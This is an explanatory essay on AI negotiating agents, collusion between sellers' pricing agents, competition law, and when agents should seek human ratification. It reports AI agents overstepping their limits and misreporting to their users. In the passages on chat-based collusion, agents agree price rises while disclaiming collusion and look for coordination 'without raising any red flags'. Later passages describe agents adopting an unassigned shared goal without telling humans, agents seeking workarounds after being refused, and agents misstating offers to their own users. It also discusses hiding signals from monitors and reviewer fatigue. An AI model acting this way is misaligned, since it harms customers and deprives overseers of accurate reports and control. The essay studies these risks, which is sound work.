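| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
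| One patient, one that ignores the future | +10% | +36% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | +7% | +42% |
| Two that ignore the future | about 0% | −29% |

With the DeepSeek model, the overcharge fell by about half when the agents differed in patience and by about two-thirds when they differed in data. Adding sellers eventually reduced it too. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, but four charged 11% above it and five only 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices.

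Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. That fits the DeepSeek results better than those for GPT-5-mini, the more capable model. A GPT-5-mini pair with unequal data still charged 42% too much. Each GPT-5-mini figure comes from only five runs, but it would be risky to rely on differences between firms to protect customers as models improve.

A plain instruction to avoid collusion worked much better, bringing the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini agents down almost to cost. But a supplier loses money by adding the instruction, and the hospital cannot check whether it is there.

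The software around the model also affects pricing. In the market for identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and updated only the probabilities of charging various prices, once every 25 periods, moved towards competition when they faced each other. An inspector who read only the prompt and the model's name could miss this difference in setup.

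Evidence from actual markets is scarcer. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted them. The algorithms weren't language models, and the researchers couldn't examine how they worked.

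The market for hospital gloves differs from both the simulations and the petrol stations. Petrol stations display their prices on signs, while a glove supplier sends its quote privately to one buyer. Its rivals may learn only that they lost the order, so they have little data, like some of the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study. The hospital can also look for new suppliers, which the simulated buyers could not do. Tacit collusion should therefore be harder here. But negotiating agents are built to exchange messages, so two suppliers' agents could discuss their prices.

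### When sellers' agents talk

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who both work at Brazil's competition authority, simulated a market with a competitive price of $6 and a monopoly price of $8. They ran pairs of agents in English and Portuguese, and in some runs they let the two agents chat before setting prices.

In the chat logs for round 17, one Gemini agent asked the other whether it had considered price collusion. They then agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents, and that either could deviate up to a set limit if it explained why afterwards. They repeatedly assured each other that explicit collusion was out of the question. In a later round, one said it was open to other ways of coordinating "without raising any red flags".

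Yet their prices didn't go up. Both agents in the English Gemini pair had a median price of $7.30 without chat and about $6.80 with it. The Portuguese pair fell from $8.30 to around $5, which is below the competitive price. These figures come from single representative runs, which is too little evidence to conclude that conversation protects customers. They do show that agents can agree to collude and then fail to raise prices. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which models did use messages to collude.

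Monitoring those messages is an obvious precaution, but Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, because this rewards them for finding less visible ways to coordinate. Agents could hide signals in their wording or in the size and timing of their bids. They may not even need to communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with long memories divided markets between themselves without exchanging messages.

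Using the same model may make coordination easier still. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) mathematically analyses a market in which two sellers take their prices from one language model, whose developer periodically retrains it on the results. If the model's recommendations follow its internal tendencies closely enough, a model that starts out favouring high prices can keep recommending them, and retraining reinforces the tendency. The sellers have made no agreement with each other, and the developer may not have intended the high prices.

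### When the law finds an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It bans price-fixing between competitors even if the price is reasonable and the scheme fails. But the section applies only if there is an agreement. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. A firm may watch its rivals and decide on its own not to start a price war.

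European Union law also forbids "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had taken part if it knew of the message, unless the agency had distanced itself from the cap or had other evidence to rebut the presumption.

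Neves and Bussmann ask whether messages between AI agents could amount to a concerted practice. The messages in their experiment would almost certainly qualify if two sales managers had written them. It is harder to say whether a firm is responsible for messages that none of its staff wrote or read.

The Court of Justice considered a human version of this problem in *VM Remonts* (C-542/14, 2016). Three Latvian firms had bid for a contract to supply food to schools and nurseries. One of them had used an outside adviser to help with its bid. Without telling that firm, the adviser was also preparing the other two bids, and used the first firm's prices to set one about 5% lower and the other 5% lower again. The court held that a firm is answerable for an independent service provider's collusion in any of three situations:

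- The provider was in fact acting under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

An employee's conduct, by contrast, counts as the firm's own. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat pricing algorithms as remaining under the firm's control. A supplier that runs its own agent would therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for a price floor that the agent had agreed to. If the supplier hired a pricing service that ran the agent, it might rely on *VM Remonts*. But the third situation would be a problem for the supplier, because as more experiments show that pricing agents collude, it becomes easier to argue that a firm could have foreseen the collusion.

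American courts have also been strict about attribution. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent at its Portland hotel had joined a boycott of certain suppliers, even though managers had told the agent not to. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an organisation liable under antitrust law for what its agents did with apparent authority, whether or not it had ratified their acts. The agents in both cases were people, and it is unsettled whether two programs can form the agreement that section 1 requires if no human intended one.

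Recent cases and statutes mostly concern a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same pricing software. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's software let landlords share confidential rent data and align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for this approach. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that several Las Vegas hotels' separate agreements to license the same pricing software did not restrain trade. The guests who sued the hotels and the software company had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another.

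Two states have since passed their own laws. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them, starting in December 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using one as part of a conspiracy or pressuring others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits more likely to survive an early motion to dismiss.

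These laws might not cover two suppliers that bought different models and never shared data. If their agents agreed in writing on a price floor, the older rules on agreements would be the natural basis for a case. If the agents merely learned not to undercut each other, the hospital might have no claim. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law that high prices alone don't satisfy.

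### Why the principals' approval isn't enough

Suppose each supplier's agent, before agreeing to the price floor, asks its sales director for approval. It gives the director an accurate and complete summary that states the floor, names the other firm, and estimates the extra profit. If the directors consider only their firms' margins, both will ratify the deal. The deal is still unlawful, and the hospital still pays 9 cents. A principal's approval is therefore not a sufficient limit on what agents may agree to.

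The conditions of ratification protect principals from their agents by making sure the principals know what they are accepting. The suppliers don't need that protection, because the deal makes them richer at somebody else's expense. Giving them better information wouldn't help, since the more accurately they understand the deal, the more reason they have to like it.

Some lawful agreements have the same structure. Suppose the hospital and its supplier agree that the hospital's orders will be filled first in a shortage. A clinic across town depends on the same supplier, and in the next epidemic it runs out of gloves. Both principals would approve this agreement, and it is probably legal. It may be justified if the hospital treats the sickest patients. But the hospital's approval is no evidence that the agreement is justified, because the purchasing officer's job is to look after the hospital.

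Asking outsiders for their approval as well would rarely work. A glove supplier may have thousands of customers, and many outsiders, such as next year's customers, can't be identified yet. Outsiders with a veto could also block deals that ought to go ahead. For example, a supplier that lost an order could veto the sale to its rival. Limits that protect outsiders have to be general rules that apply whatever the principals want, such as a rule that competing suppliers' agents may not discuss future prices with each other. A developer could train its models to refuse such discussions, so that the rule wouldn't depend on each supplier adding an instruction that costs it money.

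Defenders of ratification can reply that it would at least make someone knowingly responsible, which matters particularly in criminal law. In the United States, a person who fixes prices can face up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove intent. If two agents made the pact on their own, there may be nobody to charge. A sales director asked to sign a promise never to quote below 9 cents would probably call a lawyer instead of signing.

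But this only works if the director can recognise what they are signing. The agents in Neves and Bussmann's experiment described their plans as transparency, predictability and sharing thresholds. A director who would refuse to sign a price-fixing agreement might sign one summarised in those terms. Tacit collusion involves no agreement to sign, so the director could approve every quote individually and see only a series of profitable prices.

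The firm's liability also doesn't depend on the signature, as the Hilton and Hydrolevel cases show, so the hospital may be able to recover its losses from the suppliers without one. A signature mainly adds a person to punish, and it deters that person only if the law already forbids the deal. The hospital's purchasing officer could sign the agreement on priority in a shortage, take full responsibility for it, and face no consequences when the clinic runs out of gloves.

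## The case for requiring ratification, and what it costs

A purchasing officer's approval does nothing for the clinic across town, but it may protect the hospital from its own agent. People who want a human to approve every change of objective can argue for it like this:

1. An agent's power to act for someone comes from that person.
2. Permission to pursue an end does not include permission to replace it.
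3. A replaced end affects every later choice the agent makes.
4. Other agents cannot supply the missing consent.
5. So a human must.

The argument for ratification is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if agents were excellent judges of what people want. A man's sister may know exactly which house he would choose, but she can't buy it with his money unless he lets her. The evidence that agents often misjudge what their principals want adds a practical reason to ask them first.

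### The source of an agent's power

The hospital's agent can spend $8,500 on gloves because the hospital opened the account, set the limits and told suppliers that the agent buys on its behalf. Arguably, this power has other sources too. The model's developer shaped what the agent will and won't do, and courts sometimes hold a principal to a deal the principal never authorised.

Neither point helps the supplier's agent, though. Courts bind a principal in this way only because of something the principal did. The developer can narrow what the agent does for the hospital, for example by training it to refuse to buy stolen goods, but the developer has no right to spend the hospital's money, so it can't give the agent that right. If two agents agree to pool their principals' gains, the hospital itself has to authorize its side of the agreement.

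### Broad permission given in advance

An order to get the lowest price would rule nothing out if it also allowed the agent to abandon that goal. The agent could pay 9 cents and explain that it had switched to a better goal.

But a principal can grant that freedom on purpose. The officer might write, "Adopt whatever goals you think will serve us best." If the officer may approve a new objective after the agents have worked it out, it's hard to see why the officer may not approve it in advance.

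A defender of ratification has to concede that advance permission is a human's consent, and that nothing in the argument requires consent to come last. But the officer must have had something definite in mind when giving it, and agency law makes much the same distinction. If the officer lets the agent share delivery savings equally with suppliers, the officer can work out that a $300 saving will bring the hospital $150. An officer who allows "whatever goals" has consented to the joint-surplus deal without having heard of it, and to other deals that nobody has thought of yet.

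Programmers already give AI agents more permission than they may realise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user to approve commands one at a time. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed anything that ran through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticises "always allow" options, which reduce interruptions but widen what people trust without alerting them. A hospital could make the same mistake by telling its agent to "agree to whatever keeps our supplier happy", which sounds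 like a remark about manners but would permit the joint-surplus deal.

### When the assigned objective is wrong

The officer might order the cheapest gloves on the market, and the agent might discover that they come from a batch the manufacturer has recalled. An agent that could never set aside its given objective would have to buy them. This seems like a good reason to let agents replace a bad objective with a better one.

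But the agent can refuse to place the order, report the recall and wait for the officer to change the order or buy the gloves some other way. An agent that adopts a new goal goes further, because it keeps spending the hospital's money on what it thinks the hospital should have wanted. An employee can resign without permission, but one who stays and quietly works towards a different purpose has taken something that belongs to the employer.

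The same distinction applies to the price-floor deal. If a sales director orders the supplier's agent to join a cartel, the agent should refuse, but that doesn't mean it may start working for the hospital and sell gloves at cost.

An agent can also use refusals to disguise steering. If it objects to every rival's gloves but never to the present supplier's, it is steering the hospital's purchases as surely as if it had signed an agreement to do so. A real refusal has to be open, give reasons that the officer can check, and leave the officer free to give the job to someone else. It should also come early, because an agent that first objects on day nine of a ten-day order leaves the hospital with little choice.

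### How far a new objective reaches

When the agent overpays by half a cent, the hospital loses $500 once. If the agent adopts the supplier's profit as a goal, it could overpay on every later order, which could cost the hospital up to $24,000 over a year.

The change also affects what the agent treats as worth reporting. Suppose the supplier raises its price by a cent the following month. An agent seeking the lowest price would register a $1,000 loss and might tell the officer. An agent maximising the combined gain would register no net loss, because the supplier's extra $1,000 offsets the hospital's loss. This is a strong reason to get approval before the switch, since afterwards the agent may have no reason to ask.

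Long contracts also shape later choices, and a hospital can undo a new objective much more easily than a five-year contract, by retyping the old instruction. But what a contract covers is written down. A change of objective is harder to notice, because every order would still arrive on time and under the ceiling, and the hospital will retype the instruction only if someone notices that the agent has stopped following it.

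The objection holds for narrow changes. Two agents might agree to choose the delivery day for a single order that costs their two firms the least in total, with $300 at stake and nothing carried over to next month. A hospital could reasonably let its agent accept that change without ratification. Ratification matters more when the new objective would govern more later choices.

### Approval from other agents

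If people are slow and tire easily, perhaps agents could approve one another's changes. The supplier's agent can't consent for the hospital, because it works for the supplier. A more promising idea is for the hospital to run a second agent to check the first.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents on the same side handle a shared responsibility. It built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), which found that well-behaved models can behave worse in groups. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.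 Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

The teams tended to write programs that missed more patients with sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when the model worked alone. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

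No agent in these teams proposed a new goal. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the advantage, though they explained the news results less well.

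Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone to read and name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file.

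The safety lead in that remedy was itself an AI agent, which is the best evidence against the claim that only a human can fill this role. But it enforced a goal the researchers had set, and it held its position because they had told the manager to appoint someone. The hospital could, and probably should, appoint an agent in the same way to compare every deal with the officer's original order. That agent could detect that the joint-surplus deal departs from the order, but it couldn't make the hospital want the departure. If the officer also let the agent approve departures, that would again amount to broad advance permission.

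According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, OpenAI's agents adopted a shared goal outside their assignment during the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sought approval from one another, and none told a human.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide what an agent may settle alone, because an officer who must approve every lorry might as well buy the gloves without an agent. Five quantities matter:

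- *q*, the chance that the hospital would refuse the deal
- *L*, what it loses if a deal it would have refused binds it
- *c*, the cost of the officer's review
- *r*, the chance that an offer the hospital wants lapses while the agent waits
- *G*, what the hospital gains from a deal it wants

Asking pays when

*qL* > *c* + *r*(1 − *q*)*G*.

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, and the right side is the loss from asking, which consists of the officer's time and the good deals missed.

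For the delay deal, the chance of refusal might be 0.2, and running out of gloves might cost $20,000, mostly in postponed operations. The review takes $30 of the officer's time, one good offer in ten lapses during it, and the deal saves the hospital $2,000 compared with paying its 9-cent ceiling. Review then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 20,000, or $4,000, and costs 30 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 2,000, or $190, so the agent should ask. For the price deal, the chance of refusal is perhaps 0.01, and the hospital stands to lose or gain only $500. Asking would prevent $5 of expected loss at a cost of about $80, so the agent should buy the gloves without asking.

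The joint-surplus deal is harder to quantify, but rough numbers are enough. Suppose that over a year of twelve orders, it saves $300 per order on delivery but could cost the hospital $2,000 per order on price. Reading the proposal properly takes ten times as long as reading a delivery date.

| | Price deal | Delay deal | Joint-surplus deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal, *q* | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
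| Loss if a bad deal binds, *L* | $500 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of review, *c* | $30 | $30 | $300 |
| Chance a good offer lapses, *r* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gain from a good deal, *G* | $500 | $2,000 | $3,600 |
| Expected loss prevented | $5 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of asking | about $80 | $190 | $480 |
| Ask if *q* is above | 14.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Solving the inequality for *q* gives the last row, (*c* + *rG*)/(*L* + *rG*). This is useful because *q* is the number an agent is least likely to know. To act without asking, an agent would need to be roughly 97% sure whether the hospital cares about its supplier's profits, and an agent that has no idea can't claim to be.

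This calculation doesn't justify ignoring an explicit limit. The officer said ten days, so the agent has to ask about the delay deal whatever the figures are. The calculation is more useful to the hospital when it decides which limits to write.

It also assumes that the officer refuses every bad deal. If reviewers caught only 4% of bad deals, reviewing the delay deal would prevent $160 of expected loss instead of $4,000, which is less than the $190 the review costs. But on these figures, signing without review has an expected result of 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 20,000, a loss of $2,400, so a hospital whose reviewers miss nearly all bad deals should have its agent turn such deals down.

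### What reviewers catch

A catch rate of 4% is close to what one experiment found among reviewers who had already handled many requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment, where they approved its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Reviewing the delay deal breaks even if reviewers catch 4.75% of bad deals, so at 5% it would prevent $200 of expected loss, $10 more than it costs.

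The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was announcing an automatic check that would replace most of these requests by default. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. Most of these commands are presumably harmless, so we can learn little from that rate alone. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to read more carefully when a request is infrequent and requires judgment. A proposal to change an agent's objective is more like a plan than a command, so officers might examine it more carefully than the 5% figure suggests, provided they haven't already reviewed dozens of requests that afternoon.

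*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, beyond some point, sending more decisions to a human makes the system less safe. It compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, and a malicious request gets through. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that a user's automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of 290 reports. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

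Fatigue also makes the records an agent might learn from less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the officer approves fifty requests in a row out of tiredness, the agent may estimate that a refusal is very unlikely and stop asking. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. If the officer rejects the joint-surplus deal, the agent could agree to a "preferred partnership" instead. A refusal should therefore cover the deal's purpose as well as its wording.

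Better information helps reviewers a good deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had said to send the auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. Nothing in the request showed that the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

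With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55% of the forbidden requests. A second group saw the original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence stating what the action and the earlier steps would do together, and approved 24%. A third group saw the same facts as a chronological list of events and approved 32.5%. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance, so most of the improvement seems to come from showing reviewers the facts in either format.

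The fuller display roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 seconds to 33, and reviewers who used it rejected more harmless requests, 14% instead of 8%. If these rates applied to the delay deal, the display would prevent about $1,200 more in expected losses than an ordinary prompt and lose about $90 in good deals, which is well worth an extra 17 seconds of an officer's time.

This display suits requests like the joint-surplus deal, because each glove order looks harmless until someone connects it to the agreement behind it. An officer who reads "Approve partnership terms?" has almost no information on which to base a decision. A much better prompt would quote the instruction to get the lowest price, then state that the agent will treat 7 cents and 9 cents as equally good, which could cost the hospital $24,000 a year.

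### Waiting for an answer

Careful review takes time, and agents already spend much of their time waiting for people. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Anthropic on its own workforce. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked, and nontechnical employees would have needed about half their week just to read what their agents produced.

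An agent may be waiting for its next task or the answer to a question, so the 80% doesn't measure the delay caused by approvals. But it does suggest that any rule that sends more decisions to people will run into the same shortage. Reid and colleagues write that one way systems of many agents can fail is that oversight is overloaded faster than people can intervene.

How much a delay matters depends on the deal. Even if every good offer lapsed while the officer was thinking, asking about the delay deal would still be worth the cost of $30 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,630. Agents that trade by the second need limits set beforehand, because nearly every offer would lapse while they waited for approval and few would carry a $20,000 risk.

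### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent can save its principal's attention by asking only when the answer might change what it does. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, turned this idea into a rule. In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour on behalf of a householder named Alice. The agent knows one possible offer's value to her, say 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other offer could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. Its average value is 0.75, so the agent would propose it first and keep the known offer in reserve.

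The agent could first ask Alice whether the uncertain offer is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the agent should still lead with that offer. If she says no, the offer's average value falls to 0.625, and the agent should lead with the safe offer, which is worth 0.075 more. The order matters only if the neighbour would accept either offer. If the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting each one, that happens 64% of the time. Alice will say no half the time, so the question is worth ½ × 0.075 × 0.64, or 0.024. The agent should ask if the burden of interrupting her is smaller than that. If the safe offer were worth only 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent would lead with the uncertain offer whatever she said.

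In simulated negotiations, an agent that followed this rule did significantly better than one that never asked, as long as the penalty for each question was less than 6% of the best attainable result. It asked many questions when the penalty was small and fewer as the penalty grew.

In an earlier paper, *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding studied a stricter arrangement, in which the agent may propose or accept only offers whose value the user has confirmed. They chose this rule because an unconfirmed offer might be worse than no deal. The rule comes close to requiring ratification for every deal.

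The agent then has to decide which offers to ask about, and in what order. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, a supplier will agree to either of two software packages. The buyer might value the first at anything from 0 to 1 and the second at anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Both average 0.5, but the agent should ask about the first, because the buyer might value it at 0.9 and the agent could then stop and buy it, whereas the second can't be worth more than 0.6. For each offer, Baarslag and Gerding calculate an index *z*, the level at which the offer's expected excess over *z* equals the cost of asking. The agent asks about the offer with the highest index and stops once it has an option worth more than any remaining index. If a question costs 0.2, the first package has an index of about 0.37 and the second has 0.3.

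Their simulations also show that an agent required to confirm every purchase can end up buying nothing for a user who is too busy to answer. Once the penalty for asking a question exceeded about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away without a deal.

Both models assume that the user's preferences stay the same while the agent learns about them. A proposal to adopt a joint objective raises the larger question of how to value every offer. In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij represent a user's preferences as a formula with unknown parameters, so the agent can learn about many offers from a single answer. One such parameter could be the weight given to the supplier's profit.

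An answer may also stay useful long after the current deal. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), an agent booking a hotel may find it worthwhile to ask about seat preferences for a later flight. Without a penalty for bothering the user, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions. By the same reasoning about future use, a question about the supplier's profits can be worth roughly twelve times as much if it affects twelve orders instead of one. The hospital's agent should be willing to interrupt the officer with that question, even if it never asks about half a cent.

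### Approval as a bargaining tool

Needing someone's approval changes the negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that negotiators can gain by having less freedom. A diplomat who is free to agree to anything will be pressed to concede, while one whose legislature has set limits can truthfully say that she can't go beyond them. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games, in which governments bargain with each other and each must get the result ratified at home. He called the set of deals that would be ratified at home a win-set. A negotiator with a small win-set may get better terms, but if the two sides' win-sets don't overlap, there is no deal.

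The glove order shows both effects. The supplier breaks even at 7 cents and the hospital will pay up to 9. If the agents can settle freely and split the difference, the price is 8 cents and each side gains $1,000. If the hospital instead announces that its officer must approve every order and won't approve more than 7.6 cents, and the supplier believes this, the range shrinks to 7 to 7.6 cents and the midpoint falls to 7.3. The supplier can do the same with a sales director who won't approve less than 7.8.

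| Whose approval the deal needs | Possible prices | Midpoint | Hospital gains | Supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7 to 9 cents | 8 cents | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The officer's | 7 to 7.6 cents | 7.3 cents | $1,700 | $300 |
| The sales director's | 7.8 to 9 cents | 8.4 cents | $600 | $1,400 |
| Both | None | None | $0 | $0 |

By being strict, the hospital gains $700 if the supplier is flexible but loses $600 if the supplier is strict too. For the supplier, the corresponding gain is $400 and the loss $300. Each firm therefore hopes the other will be flexible so that it can be strict. A requirement that looks prudent for one hospital could prevent many good deals if every firm adopted it and used it to hold out on price.

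Secrecy adds another risk. If the supplier doesn't know the officer's limit, the agents may agree on 8 cents in good faith, and the officer may then reject the deal. Putnam called this involuntary defection. The supplier can reopen the talks, but it may have turned away other customers in the meantime.

The leverage comes from a credible chance that the officer will refuse. An officer who approves nearly everything provides none, and a supplier that has dealt with the hospital for a year will have noticed. Being strict about objectives has an advantage over being strict about price, because it needn't shrink the range of possible prices. A supplier that expects the officer to reject any proposal to pool gains has little reason to make one, and the agents can still bargain between 7 and 9 cents.

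*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language-model agent needs its user's consent. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In some negotiations, one agent had a user, played by another model, who could give instructions, answer questions and refuse the final deal. That agent's side earned 13.7% more on average than when no user was present.

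The gain was largest in simple contests over money, reaching 36% in a game about the price of a single item. The gain was close to zero in two games where the players had to discover mutually useful trades. This pattern is consistent with the user mainly helping the agent claim a larger share. The gain also disappeared when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", so just having someone to consult wasn't enough.

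Some agents apparently discovered Schelling's tactic and used it dishonestly. One user described a target as strong but not a hard minimum, and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations when they had a user, compared with 3% when they didn't. Misrepresenting preferences this way did little to improve their results.

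Agents also misled their own users, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on ratification. In 13% of the negotiations that involved a user, the agent misreported the talks or left out an important alternative. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller refused to lower the price, which the seller had never said. The rate of misreporting ranged from 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. An officer can't give informed consent without the facts, so the hospital should use software that the agent can't edit to show its officer the supplier's own messages next to the agent's summary.
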